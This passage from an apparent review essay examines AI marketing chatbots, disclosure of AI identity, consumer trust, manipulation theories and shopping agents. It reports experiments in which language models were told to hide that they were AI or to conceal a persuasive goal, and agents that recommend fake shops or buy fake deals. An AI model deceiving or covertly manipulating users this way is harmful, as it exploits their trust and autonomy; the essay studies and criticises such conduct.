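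That last detail suggested that the penalty would shrink as people got used to AI, and in some settings it has. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly assigned 11,000 drivers on a platform that matches truckers to loads to calls from different versions of its voice chatbot. Disclosure at the start cut the probability of a response by around 11%. Adding interjections and filler words raised the response probability by over 5.6%, made conversations 24.9% longer, and still improved results when the chatbot disclosed its identity. These drivers were getting offers of work, which people are probably less inclined to refuse than a loan, so we can't tell from the two experiments how much of the difference comes from time.

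In text chat, people now seem to know they are talking to an AI without a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label and a banner identifying it as AI. The label did not make people see the chatbot as colder or more manipulative. Between 98 and 99% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI, and almost 30% of those shown no label remembered seeing one.

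Showing people the chatbot's instructions along with the label had a large effect. The instructions included the position the chatbot would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. The attitudes of the group that saw them moved by only 6.3 points, and they rated the conversation as more manipulative. The topic was politics, and participants had to chat for at least two rounds, so the experiment could not detect people who would have left as soon as they saw a label. Early exits may partly explain the effect of Luo and colleagues' disclosure, since the calls in their study became much shorter.

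In pooled studies, Gelbrich and colleagues found that customers rate automated agents lower than human ones on many measures but choose and buy from them about equally. Miederer (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, pooled 1,191 effects and reports that customers still tend to react more negatively to automated agents. That analysis looked in particular at perceptions of warmth and competence. Much of the pooled research predates current assistants, so customers may no longer react this negatively.

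Firms and people that use AI behind the scenes can still lose trust when they disclose it. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found across 13 experiments that trust fell because using AI seemed less legitimate. The drop was smaller among people who already liked AI.

The 80% penalty is a poor guide to how shoppers will react to a chatbot in 2026. Commercial motive is probably more important to disclose now, because customers who already know they are talking to a machine can still learn a lot from finding out who it works for. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* cites a 2026 study by Farmer and Harding in which explicit signs of a profit motive could lower what people would pay for products an AI recommended, compared with products a human recommended.

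### The case for raising trust

Much advice to managers starts from the idea that firms should raise consumers' trust in AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Customers who trust an AI service buy more, stay longer and feel better about it.
2. Good AI services help customers, for example by answering questions at any hour.
3. Many customers avoid these services because of a prejudice against machines, and so miss the help.
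4. Firms can raise trust through design, wording and the timing of disclosure.

It follows that firms should raise trust, and that both sides will gain when they do.

The coefficients from Barari and colleagues support the premise that trusting customers buy more, subject to the doubts about cause and effect already given. There is some better evidence that AI services help. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reviews a 2025 field study by Fang and colleagues, in which a chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales on a large international retail platform by 16.3% compared with no service. Returns and ratings got no worse, so customers probably did not regret the extra purchases. Returns are an imperfect check, though, because sending a parcel back across a border is a nuisance and many people would keep a disappointing product.

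The claim about prejudice is weaker than it looks. Luo and colleagues attribute the fall in sales to a "subjective human perception against machines", on the grounds that the chatbot was objectively competent. But it was competent at selling loan renewals, and nobody checked whether the renewals suited the people who bought them. A customer who grows wary on hearing that a machine is calling to sell her a loan may have good reason, because a firm that automates sales calls can make a great many of them and has little at stake in any one.

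The easiest ways for firms to raise trust change how the service seems but not how it behaves. Adding a voice or a few filler words doesn't help a customer judge whether the advice is good. Late disclosure works by keeping her uninformed during part of the conversation in which she makes up her mind.

The main objection to using trust as an outcome is that trust is good for consumers only if the other party deserves it, and trust scores don't show whether it does. If deception produces the highest score, the study will rank the deceptive design first. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a small experiment on romance scams in which 22 people exchanged messages for seven days with a human operator and a language model, both working from the same instructions. The model was instructed never to reveal that it was an AI. At the end, participants gave it significantly higher overall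 trust scores than the human. When the researchers then told them that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it in hindsight.

Firms can reply that customers discover deception and trust then collapses. Mayer and colleagues also expect evidence of goodwill to matter more as a relationship goes on. This argument works well for a grocery app, whose customers see the quality of the tomatoes every week. It works much less well for loans, insurance or mattresses, which people buy rarely and can seldom compare with the alternatives they turned down.

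When people find out that an AI agent has manipulated them, they also lose trust in AI from firms that did nothing wrong. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed an AI agent's manipulative tactics during the conversation. People who saw the interface rated the agent's advice between a third and a half of a standard deviation lower than the control group did, even after both groups had learned the agent's true incentive. Trusting a manipulative agent less is sensible, but both groups also lost trust in AI generally after dealing with one dishonest agent.

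Firms should therefore become more trustworthy and make it easy for customers to check whether they are. Trust may then rise, though trust in some services ought to fall.

### Does trust match performance?

Researchers call trust calibrated when it rises and falls with trustworthiness. Too much trust leads people to accept bad advice, and too little leads them to reject good advice. Measuring calibration requires evidence of both how much people rely on AI assistants and how often the assistants fail.

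The British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults in September 2025 and reported that just over one in ten always or often rely on AI for legal advice, about one in six for finance and one in five for medical matters. It also asked six AI tools 40 common questions on such subjects and had its experts assess the answers. Which? said in its press release that the experts found advice that was inaccurate, unclear or risky enough to be costly if followed. The survey is more than a year old and predates advertisements in ChatGPT, and it asked more about advice in general than about shopping.

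*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) describes in detail the most relevant test of shopping, run by Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits. In two rounds in September 2026, Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset, and collected 6,795 answers. The questions covered online shops, other sellers and regional sites, for example whether a brand ships internationally.

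About 9% of the answers contained a risky site (15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini). Of these risky answers, 57% recommended the site as a place to shop, 34% included it without warning, and only 9% advised against it, so about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site. In one example, Perplexity presented an unrelated site as the official Stüssy shop and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

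Podqi's count of risky sites included shops that pose as a brand and sellers of suspected counterfeits, but also abandoned web addresses, which are harmless until a scammer takes them over, and sites that an answer mentioned only to warn about them. Questions about regional shops and international delivery produced risky sites 16% of the time, and large brands had about half the rate of small ones. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds, which could reflect improvements by the developers or ordinary variation in the answers. Podqi wrote the questions itself and has no data on how many people followed such links or lost money. It also sells protection against this problem, although its results differ enough between assistants that they don't look like a simple sales pitch. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports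 that Podqi's chief executive, Trevor West, advised shoppers to verify a site before entering card details.

Netcraft, another security company, got a much lower figure. *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) describes a test in June in which Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retailers. Malicious links appeared in 1.7% of 2,905 answers and made up 0.28% of all links. Perplexity did worst in this test too. Netcraft counted only live sites that attackers controlled, and it asked about big brands, so its figure is compatible with Podqi's. One assistant recommended a fake shop when asked for the official website of the department store Kohl's.

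Assistants make other kinds of mistakes when they recommend products. TechSpot reports that ChatGPT's shopping results linked to sites that imitated those of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, took orders and delivered nothing. In a test by the marketing agency Fractl, AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of runs (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). *Can you trust AI to recommend products?*, by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, reports that Meta AI recommended a portable cot that CHOICE's laboratory considers a possible suffocation risk, a result that the retailer, Kmart, disputes.

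Trust matters more when a shopping agent can also pay, because the shopper may never see the page. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) sent nine models on 6,156 simulated shopping trips. They bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time overall, but Claude Opus never did. Learning to trust one agent therefore gives a shopper little reason to trust another.

None of this proves that shoppers trust assistants too much. The surveys and tests covered different people and questions, and none measured trust and error together. Ordinary search also leads people to fraudulent shops, and may do so more often. Netcraft cites a Fudan University study in which search engines with language models filtered out 99.78% of traditional attempts to game the rankings, but tricks written for AI search doubled the rate at which manipulated content got through.

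Mayer and colleagues point out that competence is specific to a task, so a shopper could reasonably trust an assistant with some tasks and not others. She might accept its view on which boots are waterproof but still type the shop's address herself, especially for a small brand or a foreign site. It is unknown how many people do this.

### What a study of warranted trust would measure

To find out whether trust is warranted, researchers would have to vary how trustworthy an assistant is and see whether people notice. They could give shoppers a real budget and randomly assign them to one of three assistants. The first would be accurate and instructed to serve the buyer. The second would be just as accurate but instructed to favour a sponsor, like the dishwasher agent. The third would make mistakes at a known rate, including linking to harmless fake shops that the researchers had built.

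The researchers would ask about trust separately for the assistant, the seller and the platform, and would measure reliance by observing who checked the address, compared prices elsewhere, or paid at once. They would judge the assistants' trustworthiness from their own records of the instructions, the error rate for each type of question, and the products that a fair answer would have included. Later they would compare what each person paid with the best available offer, and ask people whether they still wanted to keep the product after learning who had sponsored the recommendation.

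The main result would be the gap in reliance between good and bad assistants. Suppose shoppers follow 70% of the recommendations from an assistant that serves them and 68% of those from one that serves a sponsor. Their trust then barely depends on whom the assistant serves. Suppose a new design, perhaps one that shows the assistant's instructions, changes those figures to 80% and 30%. Average reliance would fall from 69% to 55%, and researchers who measured only trust would probably consider the design a failure, even though shoppers would be following good advice more often and bad advice less than half as often.

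## Manipulation and consumer autonomy

A shopper who follows a sponsor's assistant as readily as an honest one gives the sponsor a good deal of power over what she buys. Whether the sponsor is manipulating her depends on what counts as manipulation. Many philosophers would accept that manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people decide, but they disagree about whether it must also be hidden. This matters for AI marketing because some of its most criticised techniques, such as a chatbot pleading with a customer to stay, are not hidden.

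### Influence that people cannot see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. An influence is covert when the person isn't aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by asking what was affecting their choice. The vulnerabilities include biases that almost everybody shares, such as judging a price against the first one they saw, and personal circumstances, such as an overdue bill or a fear of illness. Because the definition requires intention, a café that sells more cake on days when its heating fails is not manipulating its customers.

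Suppose a gym wants a visitor to buy a yearly membership. Showing her that it costs $240 less than twelve monthly payments is persuasion, because she can check the sum and consider whether she will still be coming in March. Locking up her bag until she signs is coercion, because it leaves her only one sensible option. Susser and colleagues point out that persuasion is almost always acceptable and coercion almost never is, but in both cases the visitor knows what the gym is doing.

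If a gym tells a customer that two places remain when there are fifty, it deceives her, and Susser and colleagues count deception as one kind of manipulation. Manipulation can also happen without false beliefs. For example, a salesman might read on her form that her father recently had a heart attack, then bring up heart disease, as if by chance, just before he names the price.

A nudge is a deliberate change to the setting in which people choose, meant to influence their choice. For example, a gym nudges a visitor if it ticks the yearly plan on her form in advance. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the idea famous in 2008, recommended nudges that benefit the people being nudged, such as defaults that help employees save for retirement, but a seller can use the same technique to increase sales. Susser and colleagues judge each nudge by whether it is hidden and whether it exploits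 a weakness or corrects one. By this standard, a nutrition label is clearly not manipulative. They consider putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly manipulative because it works outside people's awareness and relies on a bias. They add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified if it does enough good.

Dark patterns are designs that push users into choices against their intentions. They overlap with manipulation, but not all of them are manipulative. A site that makes customers click through seven screens to cancel a subscription obstructs them openly, while one that slips insurance into the basket hides something from them. *Dark patterns* (2026), an encyclopaedia chapter on online shopping, covers both practices, along with nagging, false urgency and forced action. In 2019 researchers used automated tools to search about 11,000 shopping websites and found dark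 patterns on around 11% of them, more often on popular sites.

Sellers have always exploited weaknesses that customers share. A price of $9.99 works on many customers, but a shopkeeper can't tell which ones. The law professor Ryan Calo argued in 2014 that digital commerce changes this, and he called the result digital market manipulation. In a passage that Susser and colleagues quote, he predicted that companies would learn where each customer fails to act in her own interest and take advantage of it. An online seller can test which tricks work on each customer and use only those.

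Susser and colleagues give three reasons why digital technology is so well suited to manipulation. Records of what people do online reveal their vulnerabilities. Apps and websites can adapt to each user over time and send a notification at a chosen moment, whereas a billboard reaches people only when they drive past. People also stop paying attention to an interface once they are used to it, which makes its influence harder to see.

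In the best-known example, an Australian newspaper reported in 2017 on a leaked Facebook document, according to which the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) note in *Online Manipulation* that the newspaper described teenagers as young as fourteen. Facebook replied that the analysis helped marketers understand how people express themselves and that nobody used it to target advertisements, but did not deny that it could be used that way. The episode is weaker evidence than people often suppose, because it supports the claim that platforms can detect such moods but leaves open whether any advertiser used them.

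### Rival accounts and the objection from open manipulation

Susser and colleagues take three other accounts from a survey by the philosopher Robert Noggle. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, with subliminal messages as the classic example. Sunstein similarly defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect. The second treats manipulation as pressure that penalizes refusal, but less severely than coercion does. The third treats it as trickery, as when Iago leads Othello along by insinuation and by stoking his jealousy. The hidden-influence account is a more exact version of this third account.

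In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation need not be hidden. One of his examples, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, is a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He openly and repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In an example closer to marketing, a woman called Zaire works in online advertising and knows exactly how targeting works. As she approaches thirty, she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products online. She had no plans for children and tries to ignore the advertisements, but she starts to doubt her decision.

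Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes too much depend on the victim. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride by asking what his colleagues will think of the car, and the buyer sees through it. On this account no manipulation took place, although the salesman did what he would have done to a more gullible buyer. It also seems to follow that people who could have seen through a trick share the blame for falling for it, and that governments should deal with manipulation by educating the public and leave the manipulators alone.

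Susser and colleagues can answer most of this. They say that attempted covertness is central to manipulation, and that a manipulator succeeds only if the target stays unaware. The salesman can therefore be at fault for trying even if the buyer notices, just as a pickpocket is at fault even if the victim catches him. This answer does not help with Zaire, though, because the advertisers never tried to hide from her and their method worked anyway. Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases involve someone who tried to hide a strategy and failed. It is hard to see how that fits the father, who would probably defend his tactic if his daughter challenged him.

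Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence rather than hidden influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it will show the person any reasons she has for doing so. The father chose guilt because it would work. He may well have had good reasons to worry about New York, but he would have used guilt even if it had shown his daughter none of them.

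This account covers both open and hidden manipulation, and it focuses on the manipulator's conduct, as Klenk thinks it should. It is also very broad. Klenk accepts that coercion may turn out to be a form of manipulation with force added. He also accepts that parents who make a game of getting a toddler into a coat count as manipulators, because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. Anyone who adopts the account therefore needs a further argument to show that a particular act of manipulation is wrong.

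### What consumer autonomy requires

Most people who object to manipulation do so because it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life. The standard definition of consumer autonomy in marketing comes from *Autonomy in consumer choice* (Wertenbroch, Schrift and Alba, 2020). As quoted in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good*, it is the ability to make and carry out decisions on one's own, free from influences that other agents impose. Read strictly, this definition rules out too much, because a friend who says that a restaurant has got worse influences where you eat without making you less autonomous.

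Susser and colleagues describe a more achievable kind of autonomy. An autonomous person can think through her options and act on her decision, and she would endorse her reasons as her own if she reflected on them. She doesn't have to reflect each time, so someone who buys the same coffee every week without thinking is autonomous if she would stand by the habit when asked.

*Autonomy as license to operate* (Anker, 2020) separates the conditions for autonomy inside the consumer from those outside. The internal condition combines two philosophical theories. The first requires that the desire a person acts on fit their deeper aims. A man who has resolved to eat better loses some autonomy when he smells a bakery and buys a doughnut. The second requires that the person respond to reasons. Anker's example is someone who takes out a payday loan at 1,500% a year to replace a phone that works perfectly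 well, ignoring friends who explain what the loan will cost. Even if the desire for a new phone fits that person's deeper aims, they fall short of autonomy because they don't respond to the reasons against the loan.

The external condition, which concerns the market, is that the consumer has easy access to information that is relevant, sufficient, short enough to take in, and understandable to the average person in the group the marketer is targeting. She must then base her decision on that information. Anker gives the example of Eurostar, which advertised tickets "from as little as £29" when few were on sale at that price. The British advertising regulator found the advertisement misleading. Providing too much information also fails. According to research Anker cites, only one or two in every thousand people shopping for software online open the licence agreement.

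The two conditions can fail separately. The man with the doughnut knows everything he needs to know. The bank customer who borrowed $2,000 for a boiler while her own savings earned 1% may have thought carefully and wanted the loan, given what the chatbot told her. The chatbot undermined her autonomy, and more willpower would not have helped.

Neither condition concerns the number of products on offer. A shopper facing four hundred phones, with the twenty most profitable on the first page, has plenty of options but little say in which ones she considers. A customer choosing between two honestly described kettles in a village shop has few options, but the shop interferes with her very little. Options still matter up to a point, since nobody can buy a repairable phone if no shop sells one. But *Choice freedom*, a research review, separately discusses the limits of what choice does for well-being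 and considers how much freedom consumers really have.

Marketing scholars have rarely measured interference of this kind. *Freedom from interference* (Bjørlo, 2024) reviewed 333 marketing papers on privacy, 148 of which defined or explained privacy. Nearly all were about who controls consumers' information. None explicitly mentioned decisional privacy, the term lawyers and philosophers use for freedom from interference in one's choices. Bjørlo wants marketing scholars to adopt the concept and to have it cover the period when people are still forming their preferences. A customer might be content for a shop to know her shoe size and purchase history, but object strongly if it used them to choose the moment when she was most likely to give in.

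### What people do when they recognise a sales attempt

Consumers have some defences against manipulation. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, criticised theories of persuasion for ignoring what ordinary people know about it. In their model, people learn over time what salespeople and advertisers want and how they try to get it, and use this knowledge to cope. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe persuasion knowledge as literacy in common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them.

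Friestad and Wright use the term "change of meaning" for the moment a consumer learns that an action is a persuasion tactic. A first-time buyer at a car dealership thinks nothing of it when the salesman leaves to "check with the manager". Once someone tells her that this is a negotiating tactic, she interprets it differently and can allow for it.

Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, tested this with one of the most harmless-looking tactics there is, a survey question. Earlier research had found that asking people whether they intend to do something changes how often they do it. Williams and colleagues asked marketing students how likely they were to floss their teeth, or to eat fatty food, in the coming week. Some saw only the question. Others also saw a small note naming a sponsor, which was either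 a fairly neutral body, such as the American Dental Association, or one with an obvious interest, such as an invented association of dental products manufacturers. A week later 205 of the 232 students reported what they had done:

| Times in the past week | Not asked | Question alone | Neutral sponsor | Self-interested sponsor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flossed | 6.41 | 10.00 | 8.30 | 1.75 |
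| Ate fatty food | 4.33 | 1.95 | 2.85 | 3.74 |

The question changed behaviour most when it named no sponsor. With a self-interested sponsor, the effect on fatty food nearly vanished and the effect on flossing reversed. A separate group rated how strongly each version seemed intended to persuade them. On a seven-point scale, the scores were 2.43 with no sponsor, 3.20 with a neutral sponsor and 5.89 with a self-interested one.

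The size of the flossing reversal is hard to believe. Students who apparently stopped flossing to spite a manufacturers' association may only have reported flossing less, and each version of the question probably went to only about 35 people. The pattern across both behaviours is more convincing than any single result. Two findings from further experiments by Williams and colleagues matter for chatbots. People corrected for the question's influence only when they had enough attention to spare, and explaining that such questions work as persuasion also weakened the effect.

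An advertisement in an adviser's voice probably gets past these defences for several reasons. Shoppers have spent years learning to recognise banners and television commercials, but they have learned to associate friendly advice with help. They asked for the advice, so it doesn't feel like an approach from a seller. They are also already using their attention to compare products. A "Sponsored" label discloses the sponsorship but not the tactic used in the text below it. When Salvi and colleagues added such a label and warned people in advance, their persuading agent lost very little of its influence.

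Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured persuasion knowledge in an experiment with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Labelling the chatbot as AI did not raise it. Showing people the chatbot's instructions as well raised it by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, and these people also argued back more and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. The participants were discussing politics, and shoppers may care less about who is trying to persuade them of what. Still, the result is what Friestad and Wright's model predicts, since almost everyone already knew the chatbot was AI, but the instructions gave them new information about its aim of changing their minds and how it would try to do so.

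Recognising a sales attempt doesn't always make people resist it. Isaac and Grayson's *Beyond Skepticism* reports four studies in which thinking about persuasion made consumers find a seller more credible. This response is often reasonable. For example, a shopper may notice that a firm is offering a long guarantee to win her over and conclude that the product must be solid. In the persuasion knowledge model, consumers adjust their response when they recognise a sales attempt, and that adjustment can make them trust the seller more or less.

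Persuasion knowledge also makes it hard to measure manipulation by asking people about it. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions rated the conversation as more manipulative than the others did, although less was hidden from them. If manipulation is hidden influence, the firms that hide it best will appear least manipulative in surveys that ask customers whether they feel manipulated.

### Four cases

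The rival definitions agree on many cases, including the gym salesman's remarks on heart disease, but disagree about techniques that AI marketing uses every day. The following cases assume that a manager knows about the technique and chose it to increase sales or use.

1. A supermarket puts its most profitable cereal at eye level, or an online shop puts it in the top row.
2. A clothing app infers from a customer's slow typing and the late hour that she is tired, and sends her a real discount on a coat she has looked at, valid for twenty minutes.
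3. A runner asks an assistant about shoes. Under the answer, a paragraph labelled "Sponsored" tells him in the same helpful tone that one brand would suit his sore knees.
4. A woman tells a chatbot that she is off to bed. It replies, "Before you go, there's something I've been meaning to tell you."

| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Pressure | Trickery | Careless influence |
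| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eye-level cereal | Probably | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Discount at a tired moment | Yes | Largely | Slightly | Only if the offer is false | Yes |
| Labelled advertisement in an adviser's voice | Depends on what he notices | Partly | No | If he takes it for neutral advice | Depends on why the seller chose the voice |
| "Before you go" | Not if she recognises it | Yes | Yes | If there is nothing to tell | Yes |

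Placing cereal at eye level is manipulation on most of these accounts, though hardly anyone minds it. Susser and colleagues would presumably treat it like the cafeteria's healthy food, since the shelf works in the same way whatever is on it. The influence can still be hidden even though the shelf is in plain view and many shoppers know how supermarkets arrange them, because knowing this in general is different from noticing it while picking up a box. Klenk's verdict would change if the shop put the cheapest cereal per kilo at eye level to help people find it, because the position would then point to a reason for buying it.

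The accounts agree most about the tired customer. Susser and colleagues condemn a similar case, in which a psychiatrist advertises to people with suspected depression at the times of day when they are likely to feel worst. The customer sees the discount but cannot see why it came at 11:40 at night. A defender of the app could say that a lower price is a good reason to buy a coat. The price does give her a reason, so the verdict on bypassing reason is only "largely". But the timing gives her no reason to buy, and its only purpose is to reach her when she is worst at weighing the price. Of the accounts in the table, pressure fits least well, because by ignoring the message she loses only an offer she didn't have that morning.

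The accounts disagree most about the adviser's voice. If the runner reads the label and discounts the paragraph accordingly, nothing is hidden from him and nobody has tricked him. If the tone still makes him treat the paragraph as a recommendation, Susser and colleagues have grounds to call it manipulative. They compare advertisements that look like ordinary content to a Trojan horse, designed to blur the line between buying and whatever else the person is doing. For Klenk, the runner's reaction doesn't matter. He would ask whether the seller chose the tone to explain what the shoe does for sore knees or because the tone sells shoes.

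Companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or partners, are known to use lines such as "Before you go", which make leaving feel rude and play on curiosity. Such a line is manipulation on every account except the one that requires hidden influence, at least when the user knows what the chatbot is doing. Uber has used a similar tactic on its drivers. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser and colleagues describe how the app told drivers who tried to log off that they were, for example, "$10 away from making $330". Those messages were open and may have been accurate, but they exploited people's dislike of stopping just short of a goal, even an arbitrary one that the app had chosen for them.

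Wording alone doesn't determine whether a message is manipulative. A shop's chatbot might say, "Before you go, there are two identical coats in your basket. Did you want both?" This interrupts a customer who is leaving, but it gives her a reason to stay that she would be grateful for.

These differences affect what a firm would have to change. If the wrong is concealment, a clear notice might be enough to correct it. If the wrong is choosing methods without regard to people's reasons, the seller would still have to rewrite the paragraph in the runner's advertisement, however prominent its label.

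### From hidden influence to lost autonomy

Critics of AI marketing often combine these ideas into a single argument:

1. AI marketing influences people's choices in ways they do not notice.
2. It does so by finding and using their weaknesses.
3. Influence of this kind is manipulation.
4. Manipulation undermines autonomy.

So AI marketing undermines consumers' autonomy.

Much of the influence of AI marketing goes unnoticed. A shopper sees twenty phones but not the ranking that left out the rest. She may know that the shop tailors its pages and still not know that it is showing her a particular coat because she has just been paid. But an influence can go unnoticed without being sinister, as in Klenk's example of a nurse who helps with your operation. Some AI marketing is also easy to notice, including most banners and anything with a countdown clock.

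The claim about weaknesses is much harder to establish, because knowing a customer well is different from knowing her weak points. An app that learns her size and her dislike of high heels saves her time. The methods that *Dark patterns* lists can serve either purpose. They include clustering, which groups similar customers, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to repeat whatever raises a score. Such a system might find that one customer buys more running gear after 11 pm. She may be too tired to choose carefully, or she may have three children and no other time to shop, and the sales record would look the same either way. A firm could find out by sending the same offer in the morning on randomly chosen days and comparing how often she regrets or returns her morning and late-night purchases. Anker cites research linking impulse buying with regret, so the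 worry is reasonable. Firms could measure how often it applies from their own logs, but outsiders rarely see them.

#### Can an optimiser manipulate?

Suppose that no manager chose the late-night discount. The firm set its software to increase sales, and the software tried thousands of combinations of product, price and time before selecting 11:40 pm for this customer, although nobody had included tiredness in its instructions or code.

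Under the hidden-influence account, this may not be manipulation, because nobody intended to exploit anything. That result is uncomfortable because the customer is in the same position as before, and a firm could escape the charge by never looking at what its system had learned. Susser and colleagues could say that the firm intended to influence her and is responsible for its methods, but their definition requires that it intended to do so covertly, through her vulnerabilities. That intention is easier to establish once an employee sees the pattern in a report and leaves the system running.

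Klenk's definition of manipulation as careless influence fits the case better, because the firm wanted her to buy and did not care whether its method showed her a reason to. Klenk leaves open whether the software itself could be the manipulator, but for most purposes nobody needs to decide, because a firm set the target and profits from it. Chatbots built on language models are often easier to judge, because someone wrote their instructions in plain words. An instruction to promote the sponsor's products and hide that promotion clearly shows intent.

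Defining manipulation as careless influence makes it easy to defend the claim that AI marketing manipulates people, because the definition is broad enough to include late-night discounts, supermarket shelves and probably most jingles. But Klenk's definition also includes the toddler's coat game and carries no blame, so it no longer follows that manipulation undermines autonomy in any way worth worrying about. Defining manipulation as hidden influence connects it directly with lost autonomy but covers fewer systems. An argument that uses the broad definition to show that AI marketing manipulates, and the narrow one to show that this is harmful, uses "manipulation" in two different senses, so its conclusion does not follow.

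#### Does openness solve the problem?

A clock showing "offer ends in 09:59" hides nothing from customers, and the pressure it puts on them is mild because they can close the page. Susser and colleagues would say that people can take an influence into account like any other fact once they know about it.

People can know exactly how they are being influenced and still give in. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had read the chatbot's instructions still moved about half as far towards its position as everyone else. Some of that shift may have been ordinary persuasion, since the chatbot argued with facts. Whether philosophers agree to call a countdown clock manipulative makes little difference to autonomy. A customer who buys a coat in nine minutes that she would have rejected in an hour has acted against her own judgement, even though she had full information.

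#### Doesn't all marketing shape what people want?

Susser and colleagues treat autonomous people as members of a society, who get their values from somewhere and can still examine them. On their account, shaping preferences is not enough to undermine autonomy, since schools, friends and novels would then undermine it too. They do not object to purely informational advertisements shown to people looking for the product. Anker goes further and argues that persuasion is sometimes part of what people are buying, as when customers of Nike or Mercedes pay partly for what advertising has made the brand stand for. In *The Liberating Power of Commercial Marketing*, Anker, Kappel and Sandøe (2010) argue that some marketing strengthens people's ability to act autonomously, against philosophers who think it conflicts with autonomy or at best has no effect on it.

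Other critics think consumer autonomy is a sham. Anker summarises a sociological tradition which holds that capitalism exploits consumers, and that calling them autonomous flatters them into mistaking their purchases for freedom. He accepts the criticism but keeps the concept, because the rules based on it protect people from harassment and false advertising.

One workable test of manipulation is whether a person would still want something if she knew how she had come to want it. Someone who discovered a love of mountain walking through a sponsored article will usually not mind learning how the interest began, but someone who took a fixed-rate loan after a chatbot dwelt for twenty minutes on her fear of rising prices might mind a great deal. The test is imperfect because the persuasion may also have affected the judgement she uses to look back. Still, it separates cases that the general claim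 "marketing shapes preferences" groups together.

#### Is the loss of autonomy serious?

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation damages autonomy because it can lead people to pursue ends they haven't chosen or to act for reasons that aren't their own. They hold that this is so even when the manipulator is kind and the victim ends up healthier or richer, because the main harm is the loss of control over one's decisions, and any financial loss is secondary.

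Hidden influence may not always reduce autonomy. A cafeteria that quietly steers a dieter towards the salad helps her eat well, which is what she wants. If autonomy means acting in line with one's deeper aims, she is more autonomous there than in front of the doughnuts. Susser and colleagues would reply that she no longer understands her own conduct, and people do want more from their choices than good results. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whom Susser and colleagues quote, wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better. But few people feel that way about everyday purchases such as washing-up liquid.

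*Online Manipulation* accepts that manipulation may come in degrees and that a benefit can outweigh the harm. It also suggests that people might tolerate more outside influence on what they buy than on how they vote. Its main concern is repetition. Placing a cereal at eye level once does a shopper almost no harm, but phone prompts that reach her at her most vulnerable moments, several times a day for years, might leave her with few purchases she recognises as her own decisions.

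The argument is strong against AI marketing systems that identify when a person is vulnerable or conceal whom they serve, especially in selling loans, medicines and other products where a bad choice can do serious harm. It gives little reason to object to a shop that remembers a customer's size, so it doesn't show that AI marketing as such undermines autonomy.

### Handing the choice to an agent

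A shopping agent that searches and buys for its user makes decisions for her, but this need not end her autonomy as a consumer. Floridi and colleagues, whose work on AI ethics is described in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good*, define autonomy as the power to decide which decisions to make oneself and which to hand over. A woman who lets an agent reorder detergent and spends the time choosing a violin is exercising that power. She keeps her autonomy as long as she sets the goal, can find out what the agent did and can take the job back.

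Feeling in control is a poor guide to whether a consumer is autonomous. Wertenbroch and colleagues distinguish actual from perceived autonomy, and much of the research is about the latter. *Consumer Autonomy in Generative AI Services*, for example, studies whether people feel they keep the final say when they use AI. It also mentions the worry that users will come to think "the computer knows best". If an AI agent shows its user a single product chosen by a sponsor, with a large "Approve" button, the user has the final say but decides very little.

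Delegating purchases to an AI agent might even protect people from themselves. Suppose a man who likes new phones tells his agent in January, after a bad year, to refuse any loan above 30% interest. In March he sees the latest model and asks the agent to find him a payday loan. An agent that reminds him of his instruction and makes him wait a day before he can cancel it serves the aim he chose when he was thinking clearly. It also puts pressure on him, but openly and with his advance consent. An agent that earns commission from the lender would have an incentive to find him the loan in seconds, and he would probably welcome it.

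## How far AI assistants can steer what people buy

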